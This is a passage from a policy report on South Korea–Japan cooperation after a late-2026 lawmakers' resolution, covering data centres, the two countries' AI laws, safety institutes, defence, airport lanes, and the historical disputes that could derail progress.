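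South Korea and Japan have already had one dispute over data. LY Corporation, which runs Japan's most popular messaging app, LINE, is jointly controlled by South Korea's Naver and Japan's SoftBank. After hackers reached LINE users' data through a Naver contractor in 2023, Japan's communications ministry told LY to reduce its dependence on Naver and review its ownership. Many Koreans saw this as an attempt to take the company away from Naver. The dispute faded without a sale, but it happened in 2024, when relations were already good. The partners in a joint data hub would need to agree in advance on who is responsible for a leak.

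Fukagawa's workshop discussed rules for such transfers. One speaker suggested a digital agreement modelled on the CPTPP, which protects the free flow of data, with exceptions for areas such as finance, public data and security secrets. The speaker also proposed a trusted hub for industrial data, using existing international certificates for privacy and cloud security.

Korean companies have worked on Japanese language models before. Naver and LINE announced a large model in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the Korean startup Upstage released a small one with Japan's Karakuri in 2025. These were commercial projects for the Japanese market, not the result of a treaty or summit. A single model could also handle both languages, as all the leading American models already do.

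### Robots, standards and people

Robotics may be the most natural field for cooperation. South Korea has more industrial robots per worker than any other country, with about 1,012 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, compared with 419 in Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Japan, home to Fanuc and Yaskawa, is much stronger at making robots. Korean factories could therefore supply experience and AI software, while Japanese companies could supply the machines.

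The trade association and Keizai Doyukai have discussed cooperation on AI twice in 2026. In Tokyo on 15 June, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and the Korean robot startup Neubility gave talks on robots for elderly care, and participants agreed to cooperate more. The Korean chip designer FuriosaAI and NTT spoke about reducing data centres' power use, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean and Japanese Business Leaders Discuss Cooperation on AI Power Efficiency*. The second meeting, in Seoul on 6 November, dealt with AI and economic security, as Lee Seung-woo of the news agency Newspim reports. It also covered combining Korean AI and chips with Japanese robots, according to Kim Dong-ho (2026), in *韓 AI·반도체에 日 로봇 결합…한일 경제계, 피지컬 AI 협력 확대*. That division of labour is not clear-cut, because Korea's Hyundai Motor owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics and wants to sell robots itself.

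In their January statement, the two groups also asked the governments to lead research on data-centre cooling and next-generation networks that companies would struggle to do alone. Cooling suits joint research because both countries have hot, humid summers and expensive electricity, and because an improvement would help operators in both countries without giving either side an advantage.

Kwon lists technical standards among the tasks that speakers proposed at Sendai. For example, an international safety standard for care robots has existed since 2014, but a maker may still have to show each country's authorities separately that its robot will not drop a patient. If Korean and Japanese authorities accepted each other's tests, the maker would pay for testing only once. This work needs little money, and a small manufacturer would probably gain more from it than from a declaration on AI.

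One proposal on talent goes further than the chambers' internships. A Korean economist's presentation, published by the Japanese government research institute RIETI, recommends that each country open its labour market to the other's young and highly skilled workers on the same terms as citizens. A joint fund would pay for language lessons and help with settling in. The presentation compares a 98.1 percent employment rate for Japanese students with 69.6 percent for Korean graduates, but the Japanese figure covers only students who want a job, so the real gap is smaller. Companies at Fukagawa's workshop said that both countries lack people with advanced AI skills. Training more of them together would help both countries, whereas moving them from Seoul to Tokyo would ease Japan's shortage but worsen Korea's.

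| Proposal | Who is behind it | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre in Japan | SK Group, with Nvidia processors | Undisclosed | Target of 2028–29; no site announced in June |
| IOWN AI Fund | NTT, SK and three partners | About $500 million expected | Announced in June with a preliminary list of investors |
| Linked data centres | Participants in the April workshop | None | Idea |
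| Shared factory data | Chey | No sum known | Idea |
| Care robots and data-centre efficiency | Korea International Trade Association and Keizai Doyukai | No sum known | Meetings in June and November |
| Common market for skilled workers | A Korean economist | Joint fund suggested | Idea |

### The two AI laws

A company that sells AI in both countries faces two very different laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026 and imposes duties on companies. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, mostly sets out what the government must do. It created an AI headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025.

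| | AI Basic Act (South Korea) | AI Promotion Act (Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Companies that develop AI or offer products using it, including foreign ones whose products affect Korean users; defence AI is exempt | Government, local authorities, researchers, companies and the public |
| Main duties | Tell users about generative and "high-impact" AI; label generated content; manage the risks of high-impact AI | Companies should use AI actively and must cooperate with government policy |
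| Largest models | Risk assessment and incident monitoring above a computing threshold | No special rules |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |
| Enforcement | No fines for at least the first year | Government can investigate harm and give guidance |

"High-impact" AI means systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields listed in the Korean law, including health care, energy, loans and hiring. Their suppliers must plan for risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, keep a human in charge and maintain records. The Assembly amended the law just before it took effect, mainly to promote AI, for example through public purchasing and better access for disadvantaged people.

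The rule for the largest models applies to those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations that also meet further tests of how advanced and how risky they are. A standard estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. A model that uses 33 billion parameters per fragment and was trained on 10 trillion fragments, roughly the size of SK Telecom's A.X K1, would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. In practice, the rule is therefore aimed at the American companies with the largest training budgets, and possibly at some Chinese ones. When the law took effect, the science ministry said that no existing model met all the tests.

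South Korea's AI law requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a representative in the country. This could apply to a large Japanese provider, while Japan's AI law has no similar requirement for Korean providers. Neither law is harsh. A fine of 20,000 dollars would not be a problem for a large company, though an order from the ministry to correct a product might be.

#### A hiring tool in Seoul and Osaka

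Suppose a Korean company sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In South Korea, it first has to work out whether the tool is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry. Hiring is on the list of high-impact uses, but under the ministry's guidance it also matters whether a person makes the final decision. The company almost certainly has to meet all the duties for high-impact AI if the software rejects applicants by itself, but it may avoid most of them if a recruiter watches every interview and treats the score as only one factor.

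The ministry treats an employer that buys the tool for its own hiring as a "user", so the software company must give its notice to the employer, not the applicant, and the employer has few duties under the AI law. Applicants therefore have to rely more on South Korea's privacy law, which lets people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision and in some cases refuse it. A fair hiring law also bars larger employers from asking about looks, home region or family wealth when these have nothing to do with the job.

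In Japan the company could start selling the tool without classifying it. The government's AI guidelines for business recommend fairness checks and transparency, but they are voluntary. The binding rules are older ones on personal data and on what recruiters may ask. Breaking them can still damage a company. In 2019 regulators reprimanded the company behind the job site Rikunabi over its handling of personal data. It had used students' browsing records to predict who would turn down a job offer, and sold the scores to employers. Regulators didn't order a recall of the system because no AI law existed, but the company shut the service down.

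The same product needs paperwork before launch in South Korea but faces mostly after-the-fact scrutiny in Japan. A Korean company that has done the paperwork could reuse it to reassure Japanese customers, while a Japanese company entering South Korea has to do more before launch. The two governments could help without making their laws alike. For example, they could agree on one test for whether interview software scores women lower than equally qualified men, and accept each other's results.

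### The AI safety institutes

Such tests are a job for the two national AI safety institutes. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside a government information technology agency, and South Korea opened its own in November 2024 inside the state-run Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Both develop methods for testing models, publish guidance and represent their countries abroad. Neither licenses models or can block their release. Each started with a few dozen staff at most, but under its national plan, Japan intends to expand its institute to about 200 people, roughly the size of Britain's.

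Both belong to an international network of such bodies, which also includes those of the United States, Britain, Singapore and the European Union. In a joint exercise published in June 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, including Korean and Japanese, on subjects such as crime and privacy. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the testers still needed people to check the automated grading. A later exercise, in which Korea and Japan also took part, tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. These exercises cost little and meet a need both countries share, because a developer in California may not notice that its model gives dangerous answers in Korean.

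The two institutes are known to have worked together only as part of this larger group. The two countries also share some general language on safety. APEC's *ＡＰＥＣ人工知能（ＡＩ）イニシアティブ（2026-2030）* commits its members to promoting safe, accessible and trustworthy AI, but these include the United States and China, and the wording is broad enough for all of them to accept.

AI safety does not seem to have been a priority for the business leaders and lawmakers. Lee Gyu-lee, Ahn and Park Ji-eun do not mention it in describing the special resolution and the chambers' joint proposal, nor does Kwon in describing the Sendai statement. The only safety issue known to be in the unions' joint statement is the safety of people searching the Chosei coal mine. By contrast, five days before the lawmakers gathered, the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea discussed AI safety, cybersecurity and international standards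 with Ha Jung-woo, a senior presidential adviser on AI, according to Lee Gyu-lee's *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (2026). American companies have AI models to sell in South Korea, so they have a stake in its rules.

### AI in defence

The South Korean and Japanese defence ministers, Ahn Gyu-back and Shinjiro Koizumi, met in Seoul on 28 June 2026. It was the first visit by a Japanese defence minister for bilateral talks in 11 years. They agreed on "continuing discussions on cooperating in cutting-edge technology sectors, including AI", as quoted in *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park Ji-won, 2026). This wording is weaker than the headlines, which reported an agreement to cooperate.

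The statement, as Park reports it, names no project, budget or date. It doesn't indicate whether the ministers meant software for sorting satellite images, drones, cyber defence or supply planning, and these raise very different problems. Tracking ships would require the two militaries to share sensor data, while using a weapon that picks its own targets would require agreement on who has to approve an attack. South Korea's AI law wouldn't provide guidance, since it exempts defence.

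The ministers also left out a much simpler agreement that Japan wants, on sharing food, fuel and ammunition in an emergency. Lee Jae Myung had said three weeks earlier that the agreement met a practical need but would be emotionally hard for Koreans to accept. If the two militaries can't yet agree to share fuel, they are unlikely to share targeting software soon. Search and rescue at sea looks like a more realistic place to start, though this is a guess and the ministers did not suggest it. The two militaries held a joint exercise on 7 June, their first in nine years, and an AI system that spots life rafts in camera images would reveal few secrets.

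### Joint models, national models or American ones

Advocates of pooling argue that neither country is large enough alone. Yeo Han-koo, South Korea's chief trade negotiator, told a seminar in Tokyo in April that a single country can do only so much about the rivalry between the US and China, and named AI as one field for joint work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Japan, as Middle Powers with Similar Positions, Must Strengthen Cooperation*. The trade association and Keizai Doyukai warned in January against relying entirely on outsiders for core infrastructure. Financial News' *Korea-Japan cooperation in AI and semiconductors should grow into a win-win model* (2026), an unsigned opinion piece, makes the industrial case and describes Chey's plan to combine SK's memory with Japanese materials and equipment, which would still rely on processors from Nvidia, an American company.

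Both governments are also funding their own AI models. South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a "sovereign" model. In January 2026 it ruled that Naver's entry was not independent enough because one component used parts of a Chinese model. A model developed jointly with Japan would have trouble qualifying under a rule like that. The Japanese press reported in December 2025 that METI planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a domestic model, with SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks involved.

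Even if the two countries pooled this money, they would spend far less than the leaders. Japan's trillion yen comes to about 1.3 billion dollars a year. If South Korea matched it, they would have about 2.5 billion a year, while each of the largest American cloud companies planned to spend more than 100 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. A joint team might make a better model than either country could alone, but it would have to agree on whose data to use, where to put the computers and which language to favour when the two conflict.

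American companies offer a quicker route. According to Nvidia, Lee Jae Myung shared a stage in San Francisco in July with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Broadcom and Anthropic, along with the leaders of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. During the same visit, Naver announced in *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory* (2026) that it would work with Nvidia and the investment company Brookfield to expand a planned data centre in Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts. The companies call this infrastructure "sovereign", though the South Korean data centre will use Nvidia's processors.

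Japan also has close ties to the United States. A speaker at Fukagawa's workshop said that Japan's digital agreements with Washington treat it as a joint designer of American industry in AI and 6G, while the United States still complains about South Korea's digital barriers. Japan may therefore see less need for a Korean partner. Fukagawa adds that the two countries may want different things from AI, since South Korea hopes to raise exports and Japan is likely to concentrate on services at home.

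Separate national models therefore look much more likely than a joint one, and many companies in both countries will use American models anyway. The two countries could still cooperate on much else. For example, a care robot could run on an American model, with Japanese motors and Korean memory, and someone would need to test whether it understands an 85-year-old speaking the Busan or Osaka dialect.

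## Can a resolution like this change what governments do?

The special resolution is not binding, and neither government has to reply to it. It can still lead to results if members of the unions use it to press ministries to do things they already have the power to do. Most of what the chambers of commerce requested falls within those powers.

### Legal standing

The resolution does not bind even the lawmakers who adopted it. A member who supported it on 30 November can oppose a related bill in the Diet or the National Assembly without breaking any rule.

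A resolution passed by a whole chamber of parliament has little more legal force than one passed by the lawmakers' unions. If the National Assembly or the House of Representatives urges the government to do something, the government can usually decline. The main exception in Japan is a vote of no confidence by the House of Representatives, after which the cabinet must resign unless it calls an election. But a chamber's resolution is an official act of the state, and in Japan a minister customarily promises afterwards that the government will respect it, which no minister has to do for a resolution by the unions.

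A citizen's petition can create a firmer duty for a government than a resolution like this one. When South Korea's National Assembly adopts a petition and sends it to the government, the government must report what it did in response. Japan's cabinet must report every year on the petitions that either house of the Diet has sent it.

Unlike resolutions, statutes and treaties are binding. A statute needs a vote in the Diet or the National Assembly, and courts can then enforce it against ministries and companies. A treaty creates obligations between the two states, and only their governments can conclude one. Both parliaments have to approve treaties that require new laws or commit a lot of public money. Ministries can sign looser arrangements without a vote, as the trade ministers did in March 2026 on supply chains.

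### From a subcommittee to a ministry

Joo has promised that the unions' subcommittee on the economy, science and technology will keep reviewing the business requests. A committee of either parliament can require a minister to appear and answer questions, but this subcommittee can only invite one. Its members can still use their own powers as legislators, most simply by submitting written questions to their governments. Japan's cabinet normally has seven days to answer and South Korea's government has ten. A member in each country could therefore get a public, though possibly evasive, answer within weeks about whether the government intends to reopen the special airport lanes.

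Members could also introduce a bill, which takes ten lawmakers in South Korea's National Assembly, and in Japan 20 in the lower house or ten in the upper house. The Japanese thresholds rise to 50 and 20 if the bill requires spending. About 90 Japanese lawmakers attended the Tokyo meeting, so finding enough signatures should not be hard. Getting party approval is harder, because the LDP's policy bodies normally clear a bill before its members introduce it, and lower house officials customarily expect the party's consent. The union's members would have to persuade LDP colleagues who have no interest in South Korea or dislike the idea.

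The resolution also came at a bad time for proposals that need new money. South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly to pass the next year's budget by 2 December, two days after the Tokyo meeting, and the Assembly cannot add spending without the government's consent. In Japan, the deadline for ministries' budget requests for the fiscal year starting in April 2027 had passed at the end of August. A new programme prompted by the resolution would normally receive its first funding in January 2028 in South Korea and in April 2028 in Japan. Ministries can start sooner with existing funds, and both countries often pass supplementary budgets, but requests that need little new money are easier to meet under this timetable.

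Some requests could go through an existing channel between the ministries. In September 2025 Lee Jae Myung and Ishiba agreed on rules for regular talks about problems the two societies share, such as ageing, shrinking populations and the concentration of people around the capitals. Under *日韓共通の社会問題への対応にかかる当局間協議体の運用方法* (2025), the ministries responsible for each subject lead the talks, compare policies and consult experts when necessary. The two foreign ministries regularly review the whole programme. The chambers' regional job-matching events would fit quite well into these talks, but the rules give lawmakers no role, so the unions would have to persuade a ministry to put the events on the agenda.

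### Who decides on each request

| Request | Who decides | New law or treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent airport lanes | The two justice ministries, with the airports | No |
| Preclearance | Justice and foreign ministries, then both parliaments | Probably both, for a full system |
| Wider digital payments | Mostly payment companies, shops and railways; financial regulators supervise | Mostly no |
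| Internships and recruitment | Companies and labour ministries; justice ministries for visas | No, for the measures requested |
| Joint startup trials | METI and South Korea's Ministry of SMEs and Startups | Usually no |
| AI research and testing | Science and industry ministries; AI safety institutes | No, for research and voluntary tests |

The two governments can open airport lanes by administrative order, without passing a law, as they did for the June 2025 trial at Gimpo and Gimhae in South Korea and Haneda and Fukuoka in Japan. A permanent lane needs officers and floor space. If the officers come from other desks, other travellers will wait longer, and Japan's justice ministry would have to explain to visitors from places such as Taiwan why Koreans get their own queue.

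Preclearance is much harder. Japan's immigration law requires foreigners to apply for landing permission at the port where they arrive, so a Japanese officer could not simply grant it at Gimpo. The two countries would also have to agree on what happens when a passenger refuses to answer questions, carries something illegal or asks for asylum. Canada and Ireland each signed an agreement with the United States and passed a law on what American officers may do at their airports.

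A lighter version is possible. When Japan and South Korea hosted the 2002 football World Cup together, they temporarily sent immigration officers to each other's airports to check travellers before departure. If visiting officers only check documents and fingerprints, and a colleague makes the formal decision on arrival, the system needs fewer legal changes but saves less time.

Governments have less influence over digital payments. Some Korean apps already work in Japanese shops, usually through a Japanese partner, so the law is not the main obstacle. Regulators could still simplify the registration of foreign payment companies, and a ministry could subsidise new payment readers at ticket gates.

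Chambers and companies can hold recruitment fairs without official approval. Koreans can visit Japan for up to 90 days without a visa, although they need permission for paid work. Japan's justice ministry can widen the categories for interns by public notice. The two governments made a similar change after the August 2025 summit, when they let young people use the working-holiday scheme twice instead of once. Neither parliament had to vote on it. Opening the two labour markets completely, as the presentation published by RIETI recommends, would require changes to the law.

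Startups can test most products under existing rules. For products that current rules block, such as some delivery robots, both countries have "regulatory sandboxes", which let a company run a limited trial under supervision. The two governments could agree to accept results from each other's sandboxes. Without that agreement, a startup would still have to apply in both countries.

No single ministry decides on AI, because the word covers many different projects. Joint research could begin under a science and technology agreement that the two countries signed in 1985. The AI safety institutes could sign a memorandum agreeing on a shared test for, say, dangerous answers in Korean and Japanese. Each country's privacy commission can make it easier to send personal data to a partner's data centre by recognising the other country's data protection as equivalent, as both have done for the European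 Union. Where the law requires a safety test for care robots, accepting each other's tests would take longer, because regulators would have to change their rules.

South Korea's entry into the CPTPP, which the chambers left out of their joint proposal, would require more steps than any of these, because the National Assembly and every CPTPP member must approve it.

### What became of earlier requests

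For years the unions' joint statements called for Japan to let permanent residents, especially its Korean community, vote in local elections. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1995 that the constitution does not guarantee foreigners this right, but added that parliament could grant it to permanent residents. Lawmakers introduced bills from 1998 onwards, but none passed. The best chance came after 2009, when the Democratic Party of Japan was in power and many of its leaders supported the change. But a small coalition partner and much of the LDP objected, and the government never introduced a bill. South Korea changed its law in 2005, and foreigners who had been permanent residents for at least three years voted in its local elections the next year. Many Korean politicians hoped Japan would follow, but it has not.

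The Japanese union also failed to advance a smaller measure. Around 2016 it drafted a bill to compensate the Korean war-crimes convicts whose cause Koike raised again at the 2026 meeting, but its members never managed to introduce it in the Diet. The bill would have cost very little, so money was not the main problem. Lee Hak-rae, who had campaigned for such a law for decades, died in 2021 at 96.

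Requests that need only a government decision have done better. On 1 November 2019, for example, the unions called for an early summit. Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, and Moon Jae-in spoke for about ten minutes in Bangkok three days later and held a full summit in Chengdu, China, on 24 December, although both were due there anyway for a meeting with China's premier. The summit did not settle the labour dispute.

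The reopening of the air route between Gimpo and Haneda is a more encouraging example. The route closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic. On 11 May 2022, the day after Yoon Suk-yeol became president, he met a delegation from the Japanese union and promised to prepare to reopen it. Flights resumed on 29 June. Airlines and both governments also wanted the route reopened, so the lawmakers probably affected the timing at most.

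The leaders similarly agreed to cooperate on the Chosei mine two months after the unions had called for dialogue. But divers had found human remains in the mine in August 2025, which put pressure on both governments regardless of what the lawmakers said. No comparable agreement followed on the Sado gold mine, which the unions had raised in the same statement.

These five cases are a selection, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the unions' requests governments have met. The cases suggest that the unions can help when a government is already willing and can act alone. The unions have not been able to get a law past opponents in the LDP. By that standard, the airport lanes have good prospects, but full preclearance has poor ones.

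### The disputes that could interrupt cooperation

#### Dokdo/Takeshima

South Korea controls a group of islets between the two countries that it calls Dokdo and that Japan claims as Takeshima. Their total area is less than a fifth of a square kilometre, but giving them up would be too politically damaging for any politician in either country.

The territorial dispute can stop unrelated cooperation. In November 2025 a South Korean air force display team planned to refuel at a Japanese base on its way to an air show in Dubai. Japan refused after learning that one of the team's aircraft had flown near the islets. South Korea then called off a joint search-and-rescue exercise planned for that month, and the two militaries did not hold a joint exercise until June 2026. The damage was limited, since the two countries' leaders continued to meet.

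Every 22 February, Shimane Prefecture in western Japan holds a "Takeshima Day", and South Korea protests. Before becoming prime minister, Takaichi argued that a cabinet minister should attend, but in February 2026 her government sent a more junior official, as earlier governments had. The next Takeshima Day falls weeks after the summit planned for January 2027. If a minister attends, the Korean members of the subcommittee may find it awkward to be seen negotiating airport lanes with their Japanese colleagues.

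#### Wartime history

Takaichi sent a ritual offering to the Yasukuni Shrine in October 2026. The shrine honours Japan's war dead, including leaders convicted of war crimes, and many Koreans see it as a symbol of Japanese militarism. The South Korean government expressed regret on 17 October, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul expresses regret over Takaichi's offering to controversial war shrine* (2026). Six days later, Lee Jae Myung received Keidanren's delegation and called for closer economic cooperation, as The Korea Herald reported. Both governments evidently knew how to contain this dispute, but a personal visit to the shrine by Takaichi would be much harder to contain.

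The dispute over wartime labour is less intense than it was in 2019, but the 2023 settlement depends on South Korea continuing to pay compensation through a foundation. Some victims and their families objected that the Japanese companies should pay. If a Korean court ordered the sale of a Japanese company's property to compensate them, Japan would probably respond, and the dispute between the two governments would resume.

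The lawmakers do not agree on history either. When members of both unions met on Jeju in September 2022, the Korean chairman said it did not help to expect one side alone to find a solution. Yun Ho-jung wanted Japan to stand by the view of history it had accepted in 1998. Yasutaka Nakasone, an LDP lawmaker, replied that Japan should look humbly at its past conduct in Korea, but that South Korea should respect the 1965 agreement on claims and the 2015 agreement on "comfort women", the women forced to work in Japanese military brothels. Jiji Press reports that South Korea's foreign minister asked the Japanese lawmakers for a sincere response, and that they promised to make an active effort.

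At their general meeting two months later, the unions backed both governments' efforts to resolve the labour issue, according to Jiji Press. The 2023 settlement placed almost the whole burden on the Korean side, an outcome the Korean chairman had argued against on Jeju. The lawmakers' support may have made the settlement easier to announce, but they did not design it.

#### Joo's answer

Joo wants the two countries to manage such disputes calmly while moving quickly on shared economic interests. This approach is sensible, and the events of October 2026 suggest it can work. Moon Jae-in also tried to keep history and economic cooperation separate, but Japan tightened its export controls anyway in 2019. The separation lasts only as long as both governments find it useful, because either can link the two whenever it wants.

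Opponents of Joo's approach could also argue that it lets Japan gain the economic benefits while postponing the history questions indefinitely. Those questions are urgent because the surviving victims are now very old. Min's keynote was closer to the opponents' view, since he made facing the past a condition of a future-oriented relationship. The unions partly avoided choosing between the two positions by continuing to address the Chosei mine in their joint statement. That approach is harder for problems like Dokdo, where the two countries have no humanitarian task to share.

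#### Changes of government

The resolution's best protection is support from both of South Korea's main parties. Jeong Jeom-sik, the People Power Party's leader in the National Assembly, told Japan's ambassador on 2 October 2026 that relations should not swing with each change of government or depend on individual disputes. He welcomed the Lee government's decision to keep its predecessor's policy of normalising relations, as Kim Min-ji (2026) reports in *정점식, 日대사에 "한일관계, 정권 따라 흔들려선 안돼"*. Jeong also proposed regular exchanges between the main parties of South Korea, Japan and the United States, as well as between their parliaments. The ambassador, Koichi Mizushima, asked for the party's help in keeping relations stable.

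The People Power Party risks little by supporting a policy that it started, so Lee's change of position is stronger evidence than that party's support. As opposition leader in 2023, Lee condemned Yoon's settlement as humiliating. As president he has kept it, and in 2025 he told Japanese journalists that overturning an agreement between states was undesirable. His party would have less to lose in opposition and could return to its earlier position.

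Good relations also depend on the two leaders personally. After their January 2026 summit, Takaichi called Lee's trip to her home town a "testament to the friendship and trust" between them (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Prime Minister Takaichi's Remarks at the Joint Press Occasion with President Lee*, 2026). Her term as LDP leader ends in September 2027, and a successor may not get on with Lee as well. The unions should outlast both leaders, but their members change too. All 300 seats in the National Assembly are up for election in April 2028, less than a year and a half after the resolution, and some of the Korean lawmakers who adopted it may lose their seats.

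### Reviving the Future Dialogue

In the week before the unions' meeting, National Assembly Speaker Cho Jeong-sik tried to restart the two parliaments' own forum, the Future Dialogue, which last met in 2018. Cho's office said the aim was to restore regular communication between the parliaments, according to The Korea Herald's *Natl. Assembly speaker to visit Japan, Australia to discuss parliamentary ties* (2026).

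Cho met Takaichi on 24 November, in the first meeting between a South Korean speaker and a Japanese prime minister since December 2023. Cho asked her to support the forum and to help ensure that Korean companies could operate in Japan without difficulties, and also hoped for more cooperation in advanced industries, supply chains and energy. According to IANS, she replied in general terms, calling the two countries valued friends and saying that they "must advance into a more future-oriented and stable relationship". IANS reports no direct answer about the forum.

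Eisuke Mori, the speaker of the House of Representatives, was clearer the next day and agreed that the forum should resume. According to the House, their conversation also covered travel and economic exchanges, but its account gives no date for a first session. Mori's support matters more than Takaichi's here because the parliaments can arrange a meeting between themselves. They might reasonably still want the government's approval for a forum that lapsed around the time relations collapsed.

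A revived forum would be more official than the unions. South Korea's speaker must give up party membership while in office, and Japan's speakers leave their party's parliamentary group by custom, so they can represent their chambers better than a union chairman can. They also have a say in how their chambers handle business, though they cannot force a bill through. The forum would be most useful if the speakers passed specific proposals to the committees that oversee immigration, finance or industry. If it only produced another joint statement, it would duplicate the unions' work.

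Cho's programme also included a round table with Korean companies in Japan on semiconductors, batteries, energy and AI. These subjects are much closer to the industrial agenda than the chambers' four requests are. If the forum resumes, it might therefore be a better place than the unions' subcommittee to discuss chips and AI, provided both speakers want to.

### Responses since 30 November

Neither government appears to have responded publicly to the special resolution by 5 December. Only five days had passed, and officials may prefer to wait for the leaders' next meeting.

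The lawmakers had direct access to both leaders, so they certainly had the opportunity to raise the issue of airport lanes. Joo visited Takaichi at her office on the day of the unions' meeting. He told reporters afterwards that she had asked which songs Koreans of Lee Jae Myung's age most like to sing at karaoke, according to Yoo Tae-young's *다카이치, 李대통령과 '노래방 외교' 펼치나* (2026). Takaichi is reportedly considering a karaoke session at the January summit, a year after she and Lee played the drums together in Nara. Takeda met Lee in June on his first trip to South Korea since becoming chairman in March, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lawmaker Group Head, S. Korean Pres. Reaffirm Cooperation* (2026).

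In Park's account, the KCCI gives no timetable for the talks it plans with the National Assembly and the government.

The summit will be the first obvious chance for the two governments to respond officially. A Japanese foreign ministry official confirmed on 3 December that the two sides were working to arrange it, and Kyodo News reported that they were considering a hot spring resort in Fukui, on Japan's west coast. *Japan to host South Korean president in January* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Lee's office declined to comment. The airport lanes would be the easiest of the chambers' requests for the leaders to grant there.
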